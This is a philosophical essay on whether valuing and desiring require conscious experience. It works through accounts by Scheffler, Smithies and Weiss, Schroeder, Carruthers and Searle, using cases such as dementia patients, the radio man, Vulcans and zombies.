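Rafael suggests that caring is what matters, and caring is also central to a debate about dementia. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors and families should follow the wishes patients expressed before they developed dementia. He thought that patients with advanced dementia can no longer form *critical interests*, which reflect a person's view of what makes their life good, because these depend on understanding and shaping one's life as a whole. Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, denies that patients with Alzheimer's disease always lose the capacity to form such interests.

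Jaworska's reason is that valuing doesn't require a view of one's whole life. According to The Justice's *Who decides now?* (2025), she describes the capacity to value as the capacity to care about something in a sustained and meaningful way, and cites evidence that some people with dementia keep their old values and even form new ones. For example, a retired nurse with dementia might be unable to remember last week or plan next week, yet try every day to comfort the residents who are crying, and get upset if the staff tell her to sit down. She might not be able to say how this fits into the story of her life, but comforting them would still seem to matter to her in a way that a passing wish for a biscuit does not.

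Hirsch (2023) similarly concludes that some patients in the middle stages of the disease can express what is important to them, as distinct from what they merely desire, but doesn't extend this to the late stages. These patients are still a problem for any account that requires a plan for life. They may also be a problem for Watson's account, since the nurse might be unable to put her values into words, even in a cool moment. A belief account handles her case better, because she may still believe that comforting people is good.

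More creatures may have values if having them doesn't require planning or speech. Watson says we normally think of animals as moved only by appetite and perhaps passion, with no system of values. But a dog that waits at the door every evening and is subdued until its owner comes home seems to show sustained concern for its owner.

Accounts based on caring usually give emotion a central place. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes Elizabeth Anderson's view that valuing a person or thing for its own sake involves responding to it with positive emotions, and with perception, deliberation and conduct that fit together with them in an orderly way. For example, parents who love their children are proud when the children do well and alarmed when they are in danger. A single rush of warmth towards a stranger's baby wouldn't count as valuing the baby in this sense.

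According to Drummond, some philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, which studies the structure of experience, hold that valuing necessarily involves feelings or emotions. If they mean conscious feelings, then nothing without experience could value anything. But an emotion such as alarm also has effects that we can describe without mentioning how it feels. It makes a parent look up, drop what they are doing and run. If a state that had these effects could count as alarm without being felt, then valuing could involve emotion without requiring experience.

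### Scheffler's four conditions

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler combines belief with emotion. As Kubala sets out his view, a person who values something for its own sake must meet four conditions:

1. They believe that it is good, valuable or worthy.
2. They are susceptible to a range of emotions about it, depending on what happens to it.
3. They are disposed to experience these emotions as merited or appropriate.
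4. They are disposed to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action.

On Scheffler's account, someone who values going to the opera (1) believes that it is worthwhile, (2) is thrilled by a great finale and disappointed when a performance is cancelled, (3) finds these reactions fitting, and (4) will rearrange a week to get to a premiere. The saga admirer who never opens a saga meets only the first condition. The squash player fails the first, and if he is appalled by his own rage, he also fails the third. Kubala's Rafael meets every condition except the first, which is why Kubala thinks Scheffler should drop that condition.

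A different case tests the emotional conditions. Suppose that Ruth gives a fifth of her salary to a campaign against malaria. She has studied the evidence, believes that no cause is more important, and turned down a better job to work on it. But she feels nothing about it. News about the campaign neither cheers nor saddens her, and she has never felt guilty about doing too little.

Ruth values the campaign if valuing something means believing it is valuable. On Lewis's account, she values it if she also wants to want it to succeed. On Scheffler's, she doesn't value it, because she doesn't meet his second and third conditions. Scheffler's defenders can say that she acts from commitment, in Sen's sense, to something she judges valuable but doesn't value. The word "value" can be used that way, but it is hard to accept that Rafael values football while Ruth, who has organised her life around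 the fight against malaria, doesn't value that fight.

Ruth is also hard to imagine in full. If the campaign's main project collapsed, she would presumably keep returning to what went wrong, lose interest in other tasks for a while, and look for another way to save the same lives, much as disappointed people do. If this pattern is enough for disappointment, Ruth would be disappointed without feeling it, and she may satisfy Scheffler's second condition after all.

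Ruth is conscious and presumably enjoys other things, so the consciousness requirement could be true even if she values the campaign. Her case tests only whether someone who values a thing must have feelings about it. A Vulcan is a harder case because it has no affect of any kind, and a philosophical zombie is harder still because it has no conscious experience at all.

Scheffler's use of the word *experience* doesn't settle whether a zombie could value something, because we often say that someone experienced an emotion when we mean simply that they had one. Kubala says that the third condition must at least rule out conflicts, such as being embarrassed that an opera has moved you, and we could understand that as a fact about how a person's attitudes fit together. On that reading, all four conditions describe functional states, and a zombie could meet them provided it can have beliefs and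 unfelt emotions. If Scheffler means that the emotions must feel appropriate, only a conscious being can value anything.

### Sentiments

Rossi and colleagues reject the accounts based on first-order desire, second-order desire, belief and caring, and combinations of these. They propose that to value something is to have a *sentiment* towards it. Philosophers often use this word for a lasting affective attitude, such as love, that gives rise to different emotions at different times. If you love your brother, you are glad when he recovers from an illness and afraid when he drives too fast. Since there are several types of sentiment, Rossi and colleagues conclude that there are just as many ways of valuing.

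This explains why valuing a friend is so different from valuing a mountain. It can also explain why Rafael values football without approving of it, and why the nurse with dementia can value comforting people without a plan. The unwilling addict's craving for heroin is presumably an appetite, not a sentiment. A harder case is a man who still loves a partner who treats him cruelly, and wishes he could stop. He is estranged from his love much as the addict is from the craving. The sentiment account implies that he values his partner. That may be right, since people grieve over those they wish they had never met.

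The account also needs to specify which sentiments are ways of valuing. Hatred lasts and gives rise to many emotions, but hating someone is hardly a way of valuing them. In *Neosentimentalism and the valence of attitudes*, McShane (2013) shows that some attitudes are hard to classify. People feel awe at the Grand Canyon, but also at an approaching hurricane or an atomic bomb. Being in awe of the hurricane doesn't make you like it at all, and you might well prefer it to be less impressive. Yet awe isn't neutral like surprise, because being impressed by something seems to be a way of evaluating it positively. McShane's target is a theory of what makes things valuable, but the same difficulty arises for a theory of what it is to value them.

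Whether valuing requires experience depends partly on what makes an attitude positive. McShane mentions Campbell Garnett's proposal that a positive attitude consists in, or comes with, an inclination to keep, preserve or promote its object. A system could have such an inclination without feeling anything. If an attitude is instead positive because it feels good, or disposes us to feel good, then only a being with experiences can have positive sentiments.

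### A pattern or a state behind it

All these accounts associate valuing with typical ways of acting, thinking and feeling. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, ask whether valuing *is* this pattern or is a state that causes it. On what they call the surface account, valuing something is having enough of the dispositions to act, think and feel in these ways, and having them strongly enough. On the layer account, valuing something is having a mental state that represents it as valuable, and the dispositions are only the usual effects of that state.

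In Jahn and Beck's main example, Barak has long been a devoted partner to Abby. Then he becomes severely depressed. He no longer tries to settle their quarrels, hardly reacts to what happens to her, and forgets about her needs. He still says, sincerely, that he values the relationship. On the layer account, he can be right, because he may still represent the relationship as valuable. On the surface account, he has stopped valuing it. Jahn and Beck point out that the two accounts would still differ if his condition had another cause, so it isn't enough to reply that depression only prevents his dispositions from showing.

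The layer account leaves open whether valuing requires experience, unless only conscious beings can represent something as valuable. On this account, a thermostat doesn't value anything, because it represents at most a temperature.

*A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) defends a version of the surface account that explicitly mentions experience. Someone who wants their daughter to do well at school has behavioural dispositions, such as encouraging her; cognitive ones, such as making plans that fit her success; and phenomenal ones, such as feeling good when she succeeds and anxious when she doesn't work. In Schwitzgebel's view, valuing differs from wanting only in emphasis. "Valuing" sounds more long-term and more closely tied to intellectual endorsement, so it would be odd to say that a dieter *values* eating a slice of cake.

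A person can value something without matching the whole pattern. Schwitzgebel compares valuing to being an extravert, which does not require enjoying every party. So there are in-between cases, where it is not quite right either to say that a person has the attitude or to deny it. The dieter who reaches for the cake while saying "I shouldn't" is one. The unwilling addict may be another, and so may Ruth, who has most of the behavioural and cognitive dispositions that go with valuing a cause but none of the feelings.

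The zombie would be a similar case, but it lacks the phenomenal dispositions for everything it pursues. Schwitzgebel holds that aliens with a very different inner architecture would have desires if they matched the pattern closely enough, so it wouldn't matter what the zombie was made of. But it's unclear from his account whether a zombie that matched all of the behaviour and thinking but none of the experience would be close enough. Schwitzgebel describes Dennett's interpretationism as a close cousin of his view, with one crucial difference being that standard interpretationism gives less prominence to conscious experience. On Schwitzgebel's account, an interpretationist who ascribed the same values to a zombie and its conscious twin would be leaving out part of what the twin's values consist of.

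## Whether wanting depends on feeling

On Lewis's account, valuing something is desiring to desire it, so a being that could not desire anything would have no values. Whether a being without experience could desire anything depends on the theory of desire. A zombie wants more or less what its conscious twin wants if desire is defined by what it disposes us to do, but wants nothing if desire is defined by what it disposes us to feel.

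### Wanting as a disposition to act

According to the *motivational theory*, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. In a cruder version that leaves out belief, to want something is just to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the cruder version implies that a woman who stutters wants to stutter. If she wanted to, she would look for situations that she thought would make her stutter, and she doesn't.

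Defining a desire as a disposition to do what one believes will bring about an outcome still counts some unwanted outcomes as desired. The philosopher Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and who gets so nervous about it that she serves that way. She meets the definition, but she doesn't want to double fault. Some philosophers therefore define a desire as a state whose function is to produce action. On this definition, the player's belief isn't a desire to double fault, because it causes the mistake without having the function of causing it.

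None of these versions mentions experience. If a zombie goes to the fridge for a mango, and to the shop instead when it believes the fridge is empty, it wants a mango.

### The Weather Watchers

The *hedonic theory* defines desire by pleasure. Galen Strawson, who is sympathetic to it, suggested in *Mental Reality* (1994) that desire is linked primarily to being pleased if something happens and displeased if it doesn't, and only secondarily to action. Smithies adds a reference to belief, since people can't be pleased about good news they haven't heard. On this version, you want something to be so if you are disposed to feel pleased when you believe it is, or displeased when you believe it isn't.

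Strawson's best-known example is the Weather Watchers, a race of intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have thoughts and emotions, but they are neither able nor disposed to behave in any way. If the thought of sunshine delights them and the thought of rain makes them gloomy, it seems natural to say that they want it to be sunny, but the motivational theory implies that they want nothing.

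A motivational theorist could reply that the Weather Watchers only *wish* for sunshine, as someone might wish they had never been born. Smithies answers that the Weather Watchers' feelings give them reasons, as desires normally do. If they came to believe that prayer could stop the rain, they would have some reason to pray, even though nothing would move them to do it.

The example makes it plausible that feeling is enough for wanting, but a defender of the consciousness requirement needs to show that wanting requires feeling, and the example doesn't show that. It doesn't count against the action claim either, because that claim covers only things that act, and the Weather Watchers never act.

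Lewis's example of the madman separates feeling from motivation in someone who does act. The madman feels pain as we do, but his pain has very different causes and effects. In Smithies's version, the madman holds his hand over a flame and finds the pain as awful as anyone would, but the pain moves him to keep his hand there. The motivational theory implies that he wants the pain to continue. Smithies thinks it is more plausible that he wants it to stop but can't act on that desire. If so, an observer who judged only by his behavior would infer the opposite of what he wants.

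It is hard to be sure what we are imagining here. If the madman also planned his escape from the flame, or begged other people to pull him away, the motivational theorist could say that he wants the pain to stop after all. If he did neither, it becomes less clear that he dreads the pain as we would.

### Pleasure in what we imagine

Depression seems to be a problem for Strawson's version. Smithies describes Barbara, who is depressed without knowing it. She asks a bartender not to change the channel because she wants to keep watching a match, but she feels nothing when he agrees. Strawson can say that she is still disposed to feel pleased but her depression is blocking the disposition, just as a glass wrapped in foam is still fragile.

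That reply doesn't work for Charlotte. She once saw a sport called bossaball and would love to see it again, but only because she doesn't know whether she ever will. If she learned either that she would see it or that she never would, she would immediately lose all interest. So she has no disposition to feel pleased when she believes she will get what she wants, or displeased when she believes she won't. Yet she does want to watch bossaball, and she can know that she wants to without knowing how she would feel if the question were settled.

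This is why Smithies's own theory refers to what we imagine, not what we believe. When Charlotte pictures herself watching bossaball, she likes what she pictures, and her beliefs need not change.

The pleasure has to be *in* what you imagine. Suppose a quirk of your brain gives you a pleasant tingle in your toes whenever you imagine rain. That doesn't mean you want it to rain, since you're enjoying the tingle. Similarly, people who enjoy imagining scenes from a horror film may only be enjoying the thrill of being frightened. Daydreams are a harder case for the theory. If I like to imagine leaving my family and living alone in the woods, the theory seems to imply that I want to do it. Smithies accepts that I may want to, though much less than I want to stay.

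The theory has the advantage of explaining how we know what we want. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you can imagine having one and notice how you feel about it. If wanting the wine were only a disposition to act, this feeling would at best be evidence of your desire, and you would have to infer the desire, as you infer other people's desires. But this explains only how beings with feelings know their desires. A being without feelings might have desires and find out about them in some other way, or not at all.

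The theory also implies that we often do things without wanting to. Someone who walks through the heat to buy beer may take no pleasure in the thought of the walk, and someone who does their duty may take none in the thought of doing it. Smithies accepts that such people may not want to do what they do. The walker acts from a desire for beer and a belief about how to get it, and the dutiful person acts from the belief that the act is right. Ruth, who works against malaria without feeling anything about it, could be like the dutiful person. If so, she doesn't want the campaign to succeed, but she may still value it by believing that it is good.

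### The argument from reasons

The most ambitious argument for tying desire to feeling starts from an example by the philosopher Warren Quinn. He imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that this behaviour is not a reflex. Someone in this state will go into a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes someone has wired them with explosives.

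Quinn thinks that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios, even when it would cost him nothing. Smithies and Weiss agree, and build an argument on this verdict. With the steps spelled out, it goes like this:

1. If you want something for its own sake, your desire gives you some reason to pursue it.
2. A bare disposition to act, like the radio man's, gives you no reason to do anything.
3. So wanting something for its own sake is more than being disposed to act.
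4. What the radio man lacks is any feeling of attraction to turning on radios, or any disposition to feel it. Nothing else could give him a reason in the way that desires do.
5. So to want something for its own sake is to feel attracted to it, or averse to its absence, or to be disposed to have such feelings.
6. Only a being with experiences can have such feelings.
7. So only a being with experiences can want anything for its own sake.

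A reason here is whatever makes an action sensible from the agent's point of view, and other reasons can outweigh it. If you want gin, you have some reason to drink what you think is a glass of gin, even if it is really petrol. Smithies and Weiss think even someone with a sudden desire to drink a can of paint has some reason to drink it, though a weak one compared with the reason not to be sick.

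The argument concerns only *basic* desires, which don't rest on other desires or on beliefs. You can want to swallow cod liver oil for your joints without feeling attracted to swallowing it. But that desire depends on your desire to be free of pain, and Smithies and Weiss think every chain of desires like this ends in something that attracts or repels us.

Smithies and Weiss defend premise 2 by considering what the radio man would find if he asked himself why he keeps turning on radios. He doesn't feel like listening to anything, he doesn't enjoy flicking switches, and it does nobody any good. He would have to conclude that nothing counts in favour of it. They hold that you have a reason only if it would be rational for you to believe, on reflection, that you have it. A feeling of attraction meets this condition. You can tell by introspection that turning on the radio appeals to you, and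 its appeal seems to count in favour of doing it.

The requirement that whatever gives you a reason be available when you reflect may favour experience less than it appears to. A state can be available for reasoning and report without being felt, at least if access consciousness can occur without phenomenal consciousness. A zombie would also say, after some thought, that turning on the radio appeals to it. Smithies and Weiss would answer that the zombie could find only a tendency to approach radios, and that noticing a tendency in yourself gives you no reason to act on it. That may be right, but it assumes that no unfelt state could count as finding something appealing.

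### Whether desires give reasons at all

Some philosophers reject premise 1 because they think desires *never* give us reasons. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* sets out what may be their best argument. Suppose you do something because it ultimately leads to something you want for its own sake. If you have a reason to want that end, the reason justifies what you do, and the desire adds nothing. If you have no reason to want it, your desire is arbitrary, and it is hard to see why an arbitrary desire should justify anything. Derek Parfit therefore said that desire-based theories of reasons are "built on sand". These philosophers think you should pull a drowning child out of a pond because it would be good for the child to live, whether or not you care.

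Ordinary choices seem to count against this view. For example, being in the mood for chocolate ice cream seems a perfectly good reason to order chocolate and not vanilla. Heathwood replies that your reason is the enjoyment you will get from eating it, and that your mood is only a good guide to what you will enjoy. This reply works even if enjoying something consists partly in wanting the experience you are having, because that desire would arise later, while you are eating, and would be only one part of the enjoyment that gives you the reason.

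Ruth Chang has a purer example, in which a donkey stands between two identical bales of hay and simply feels like having the one on the left. It would enjoy both equally. It would be odd for the donkey to go right, and Chang infers that feeling attracted to the left bale gives it a reason to go left. Shaw (2020), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, explains the oddness differently. Suppose someone knows that a shop closes at five and that it is now six, but doesn't conclude that the shop is closed. We would think something had gone wrong in their mind. Likewise, going right would be a sign that the donkey's mind wasn't working normally, even if the attraction gave it no reason to go left.

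Smithies and Weiss answer the charge of arbitrariness by comparing basic desires to perceptions. Seeing a tree gives you a reason to believe it is there, even if you had no reason to see it. They argue that being attracted to something likewise gives you a reason to pursue it, even if you had no reason to be attracted to it. I find the comparison helpful but incomplete. We trust our eyes partly because we think they are usually accurate about the world, and it is less clear what a taste for chocolate could be right or wrong about.

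If desires never give reasons, the radio man's lack of a reason doesn't show that he lacks a desire. Like everyone else, he would have a desire that moves him but doesn't justify what he does.

### Whether the radio man lacks a judgement

Quinn himself concluded instead that a disposition can't make an action sensible unless the agent also thinks the action leads to something good or away from something bad. On this view, the radio man lacks a judgement of value. That would undermine premise 4, because it isn't obvious that one has to feel anything to judge that something is good.

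Smithies and Weiss reply that this requirement is too demanding for animals and babies. A hungry animal has a reason to look for food, though it may have no concept of good. People can also have reasons that go against their own judgement. In *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but his sympathy for Jim gives him a good reason to help. A judgement alone also wouldn't give the radio man a reason to turn on radios. If he decided, for no reason, that it is good for radios to be on, turning them on would be just as pointless as before.

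These replies seem strong, but they don't rule out having reasons without desires. Smithies and Weiss deny only that a *groundless* belief about value can give anyone a reason. They allow that if you have good grounds to believe that something is worth doing, you have a reason to do it, whether or not you desire it. So a Vulcan with good grounds to believe that science is worth advancing would have a reason to advance it, even without a basic desire to do so, and its work wouldn't be pointless in the way that turning on radios is.

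### Whether the feeling or its function gives the reason

Shaw accepts that attractions can help to make an action rational, but doubts that they do so because of how they feel. In Shaw's main example, a device in someone's brain interferes with the mechanisms that normally produce and regulate attraction, so they feel attracted to acquiring saucers of mud. The attraction feels just like any other. If the feeling were enough, this person would have some reason to acquire saucers of mud, but Shaw thinks they have none. Pain is different, because if damaged nerves make your leg hurt when nothing is wrong with it, you still have a reason to take a painkiller.

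Shaw's alternative draws on Peter Railton's account of what attraction does. When you see someone enjoying a cold beer, the idea of having one becomes attractive, and this moves you to buy one. The attraction also creates an expectation of how good the beer will be. If the beer disappoints you, you will be less drawn to it next time. When this system works normally, it steers us towards things that tend to be good for us, and Shaw suggests that this is why it is reasonable to act on our attractions. The brain device breaks the system, so this reason no longer applies to the attraction to mud.

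Smithies and Weiss could treat the mud as they treat the paint, and say that the person has a weak reason to get some. I don't find this absurd. If I felt drawn to keeping a saucer of mud on the windowsill, and it did no harm, that might be reason enough to keep one there. They would find it harder to say this about another of Shaw's examples, a professor whose racial hatred makes him feel averse to some of his students. They could deny that his aversion is basic, because it rests on racist beliefs. But then they would need to say the same of every aversion that comes from hatred, including those that don't rest on any belief.

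Even if Shaw is right, the examples show only that a feeling of attraction isn't enough to give someone a reason. An attraction might give someone a reason only if it both feels a certain way and comes from a system in working order. Only beings with experiences would then have reasons of this kind, so the argument's conclusion would still follow.

Railton's account does reveal a weakness in the radio example, however. The radio man lacks more than a feeling. Nothing he hears when the radio comes on could disappoint him, and nothing that happens makes him more or less keen to turn on the next one. So we can't tell whether his state seems pointless because he feels nothing or because he never learns from how things turn out. A better test would be a radio man who looks forward to turning on radios, is let down when one is broken, and gradually loses interest if that keeps happening, but who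 feels none of this. It is much less obvious to me that he has no reason to turn on radios.

### Wanting as a kind of learning

In experiments on rats, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that pleasure and motivation can occur without each other. Rats lick their lips when they like a taste. Injections of amphetamine, which raise levels of the chemical dopamine, made rats run faster towards sugary food but didn't make them lick their lips more often when they ate it. The injected rats would even eat food that seemed to disgust them, while shaking their heads and wiping their mouths. Rats with very little dopamine took hardly any interest in food, and might starve unless someone fed them, but they still licked their lips when they tasted sugar.

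Berridge describes this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking". On the hedonic theory, the rats on amphetamine may not want the food. Smithies compares them to the radio man, since something moves them towards food they probably take no pleasure in imagining. The experiments show that the mechanisms of motivation and pleasure are separate enough for us to change one without the other. They don't refute either theory, because each side can describe the results in its own terms.

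Timothy Schroeder argues that we should use neuroscience to find out what desire is, just as we learned what water is by studying it. According to Schroeder, the brain's dopamine-releasing *reward system* is the common cause of the actions, feelings and patterns of attention typical of desire. This system also controls an unconscious form of learning. When an outcome counts as a reward, the system strengthens the tendencies that led to it. Schroeder concludes that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this kind of learning, and that action and pleasure are only the usual effects of desire.

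This explains how a desire can keep the same strength while its effects vary. When you are half asleep, you may be slow to help your daughter and feel little at the thought of her doing well, but you still want her to do well just as much.

Carolyn Morillo also identifies desire with something in the reward system, but thinks the system's activity *is* pleasure. The evidence seems to favour Schroeder, because rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy tastes.

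On Schroeder's theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel anything could still want it to be sunny, provided that it could represent sunny days and learn from them in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry grants that this is hard to accept. The theory also seems to imply that an old dog that could no longer learn from rewards would have no desires, even if it still trotted to its bowl every evening. Schroeder can reply that discoveries are often surprising. But discovering what causes our desires wouldn't show that nothing could have desires without that cause.

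Schroeder's approach also challenges an assumption behind premise 1. Smithies and Weiss claim that nothing deserves the name "desire" unless it gives us reasons, because giving reasons is part of our ordinary idea of desire. But if desire is a natural process whose nature we have to discover, as we did with water, our ordinary idea of it may be wrong, and we have to argue separately about whether it gives us reasons.

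### Pleasure that nobody feels

One can also accept that desire depends on pleasure but deny that it depends on experience. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a short piece about his 2025 book, Carruthers describes how we decide what to do. When you imagine going for a swim, systems in your brain evaluate the imagined swim and respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. This response becomes part of your representation of the swim, so that you represent it as pleasant or unpleasant. Carruthers thinks that a desire is a representation with pleasure built into it.

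So far, this is close to Smithies's theory. But Carruthers understands pleasure as a representation of *adaptive value*, roughly how much something would help a creature to survive and reproduce, though we notice only that some things seem more pleasant than others. Like any representation, pleasure can be wrong, as when an animal enjoys a sweet fruit that is poisonous. It can also be unconscious. When you eat sugar or fat, your gut sends reward signals to parts of the brain beneath the cortex, and Carruthers counts these as pleasure although you don't feel them.

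If Carruthers is right, premise 6 of the argument from reasons is false, or at least needs its own defence, because attraction would require valence but the valence wouldn't have to be felt. Smithies can reply that pleasure is by definition a feeling, so whatever the gut sends to the brain isn't pleasure. This dispute is partly about a word. The main question is whether an unfelt signal can do what we expect attraction to do, including making it sensible to pursue something. A signal about fat seems too simple to amount to wanting anything in particular, but an unfelt response to an imagined swim might not be.

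Carruthers's example of unconscious pleasure involves creatures that are conscious of many other things, so someone could accept it and still hold, as Strawson does, that a being with no conscious life at all has no desires.

### Two senses of wanting

Some of this disagreement may be due to an ambiguity in the word "want". Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, discusses a case from Justin Gosling. Gosling badly wants to go for a walk, but a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company. With a sinking heart, he spends the afternoon with the acquaintance instead. He would say that he didn't want to visit him at all. But nobody forced him, so in another sense he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted a walk. Parfit gives another example. A friend who says "I don't want us to do what I want us to do" isn't contradicting herself if she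 wants you to choose.

Wayne Sumner called the two kinds of wanting behavioural and attitudinal desire. You have a *behavioural desire* for something if you are disposed to try to get it, for whatever reason. You have an *attitudinal desire* for it if you find it appealing, or are disposed to respond to it with enthusiasm or some other positive affect. Gosling had a behavioural desire to visit his acquaintance and an attitudinal desire to go for a walk.

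The strength of a behavioural desire also depends on what you would choose over what, while the strength of an attitudinal desire depends on how much the thing attracts you. In an example that Heathwood takes from Fred Feldman, Lois is at a museum when she hears some visitors say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She doesn't want to be eaten either, and if she had to choose, she would give up almost anything else she wanted that day to avoid it. But she knows that it won't happen, so the thought barely moves her. Her behavioural desire not to be eaten is therefore extremely strong, even though her attitudinal desire is close to nothing.

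Heathwood uses the distinction to argue that only attitudinal desires bear on how well someone's life is going. Suppose a smoker spends a month resisting constant cravings. In the behavioural sense, what he most wants at every moment is to avoid smoking, and he succeeds, yet he has a miserable month. If getting whatever we are disposed to pursue were good for us, the month would have been wonderful for him.

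The distinction also removes much of the conflict between the two theories of desire. The motivational theory is roughly right about behavioural desires, and the hedonic theory is more promising as an account of attitudinal ones. The radio man has only a behavioural desire to turn on radios, while the Weather Watchers have only attitudinal desires about the weather. Smithies and Weiss more or less accept this, since they recognise a broad class of motivational states that explain what both conscious and unconscious creatures do, though they refuse to call all of these states desires.

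The distinction does not settle which kind of desire matters for having values. If behavioural desire is enough, the action claim is true of anything that pursues ends in light of its beliefs, but it means little more than that such things pursue ends. The radio man would value having radios on, which is hard to believe. Attitudinal desire seems closer to valuing, because it explains why Rafael values football even though he thinks it is a waste of time. But Ruth has no attitudinal desire for her campaign to succeed, and a Vulcan has no attitudinal desires at all, although both work for years towards something they judge important. Whether a Vulcan's aims would matter morally is a separate question.

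Even if valuing requires attitudinal desire, the consciousness requirement follows only if attitudinal desire requires experience. It does if finding something appealing is always a way of feeling, or being disposed to feel. If affect can occur without being felt, a zombie might find things appealing in every way except that it would not experience doing so. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, argues that if it is good for a being to have its desires fulfilled, there are good reasons to think some beings with no capacity for consciousness have a welfare.

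## Whether any thought or desire can exist without consciousness

If a zombie found a swim appealing, it would be in a state about swimming. Some philosophers think that nothing in a zombie could be about swimming, or about anything else, because aboutness depends on consciousness. If they are right, the consciousness requirement follows without any claim about pleasure:

1. To value something is to be in a mental state that is about it.
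2. Only a being with experiences can be in mental states that are about anything.
3. So only a being with experiences can value anything.

Philosophers call a mental state that is about something, such as a belief, hope, fear or intention, an *intentional state*. Premise 1 fits most accounts of valuing, since desires, beliefs and sentiments are all about things. Someone could reject the premise by saying that a bacterium values sugar simply because it swims towards it, even if nothing inside the bacterium represents sugar. On that view, valuing sugar means only having it as a goal.

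Unlike the hedonic theory of desire, this argument allows a Vulcan to have values, since a Vulcan can think about science without enjoying it.

### Searle's accessibility claim

People have many beliefs and desires that they aren't conscious of, which is consistent with premise 2. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, Searle (1990) argues that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious.

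His argument depends on how a state represents its object. People in Metropolis admire Superman and hardly notice Clark Kent, although the two are the same man. Their admiration represents him as a flying hero and not as a shy reporter. Searle calls this feature of a state its *aspectual shape*. In the simplified version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), he reasons as follows:

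1. Every intentional state has an aspectual shape.
2. Only conscious states and dispositions to have conscious states have an aspectual shape, because unconscious physical and functional facts can't settle how a state represents its object.
3. So every intentional state is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

A man might think he doesn't care about money, and realise only when he loses it that he always did. Searle can say that the man valued money all along, because his attitude could have become conscious. A zombie that behaved exactly like him would never have valued money, because nothing in it could become conscious. The claim also lets Searle separate real desires from as-if ones, such as a lawn's thirst, which could never become conscious.

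The philosopher Robert Van Gulick objects that the notion of aspectual shape already contains the notion of consciousness. If aspectual shape means how an object appears to someone in experience, then by definition only conscious beings have states with aspectual shapes. If it means only that a system can treat one object differently under different descriptions, an unconscious system could do that too. A program might keep separate files on Superman and Clark Kent and send a birthday card to only one of them. Searle would say that the files are about anyone only because people use them that way, but he needs a further argument to show it.

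Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, object that it is hard to say what "accessible in principle" means. If it means only that we can conceive of the state being conscious, nearly every unconscious state qualifies, including the grammatical rules that Searle wants to exclude. If it means that the same state could have been conscious, Searle's claim may be false, because making a state conscious often changes what it does. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can guess its first letter more often than chance, but you can't say the word until you remember it. Fodor and Lepore suggest that these may be two different states, so that the unconscious one could never have been conscious, just as a particular whisper perhaps could not have been a shout.

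This objection weakens Searle's principle more than it weakens the consciousness requirement. Fodor and Lepore find it plausible that there can be no "intentional zombies", creatures that have intentional states but can't have conscious ones. They point out that cognitive science doesn't need such creatures, since as far as anyone knows, all the unconscious states it describes belong to creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. But they complain that Searle never explains why aboutness should depend on consciousness rather than, as they joke, on the humidity.

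### Aboutness that comes from experience

Defenders of *phenomenal intentionality* try to explain this. They hold that some experiences are about things just by being the experiences they are, and that other states get their aboutness at least partly from those experiences.

Horgan and Tienson (2002) ask us to imagine a creature whose experiences have always been exactly like yours, though it may be a brain in a vat that receives signals from a computer. When you see a picture hanging crooked, it has the same experience. Its experience is wrong, because there is no picture, but it can be wrong only if it represents a picture as hanging crooked. Since we have assumed only that the creature has these experiences, Horgan and Tienson conclude that experience alone is enough for a mental state to be about something. They extend this to thoughts about absent things, such as the thought that there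 is beer in the fridge, because they believe having such a thought also feels a certain way. Brian Loar similarly argues that experiences purport to refer to things even when nothing is there, while relations to the outside world determine what, if anything, they actually refer to.

The example supports the claim that experience is *enough* for aboutness, but Premise 2 requires that aboutness be impossible without experience. The main argument for this is that behaviour and causal links don't settle what a state is about. Whenever you see a rabbit, you also see a collection of undetached rabbit parts. A thought about rabbits and a thought about such collections would have the same causes and lead to the same behaviour, so it is hard to see what physical fact could make your thought about one and not the other. Saul Kripke gives a similar example from arithmetic. "Quus" works like "plus" when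 both numbers are below 57 but otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both "plus" and "quus".

Horgan and Tienson reply that you can tell which thought you are having, because thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from thinking about collections of undetached rabbit parts. A zombie has no such feeling, so if it spent its life protecting rabbits, nothing would determine whether it valued rabbits or collections of rabbit parts.

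Moving from this to premise 2 has several problems. One is that having an indeterminate value is different from having none. The zombie would shelter the same animals on either interpretation, and we could reasonably say that it values rabbits even if the question about parts has no precise answer. Dennett accepts this much indeterminacy about ordinary people.

Experience may also fail to settle what our thoughts are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment that Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, tried on himself. He thought to himself that George Bush was President, and noticed sounds and images from one of Bush's speeches. After a short break he had the same thought and noticed nothing distinctly Bush-like. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can accept that different experiences have the same content, but they still need some experience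 that fixes the content the second time. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, find reason to doubt that experience determines the content of any thoughts beyond perception. This matters for values because we can value honesty or scientific progress, which we can't perceive as we perceive a crooked picture.

The argument is also a problem for anyone who thinks that consciousness is physical. If no physical facts determine what we are thinking about, but consciousness does, then consciousness must be something more than the physical facts. Many philosophers would rather conclude that some physical fact does determine what we are thinking about.

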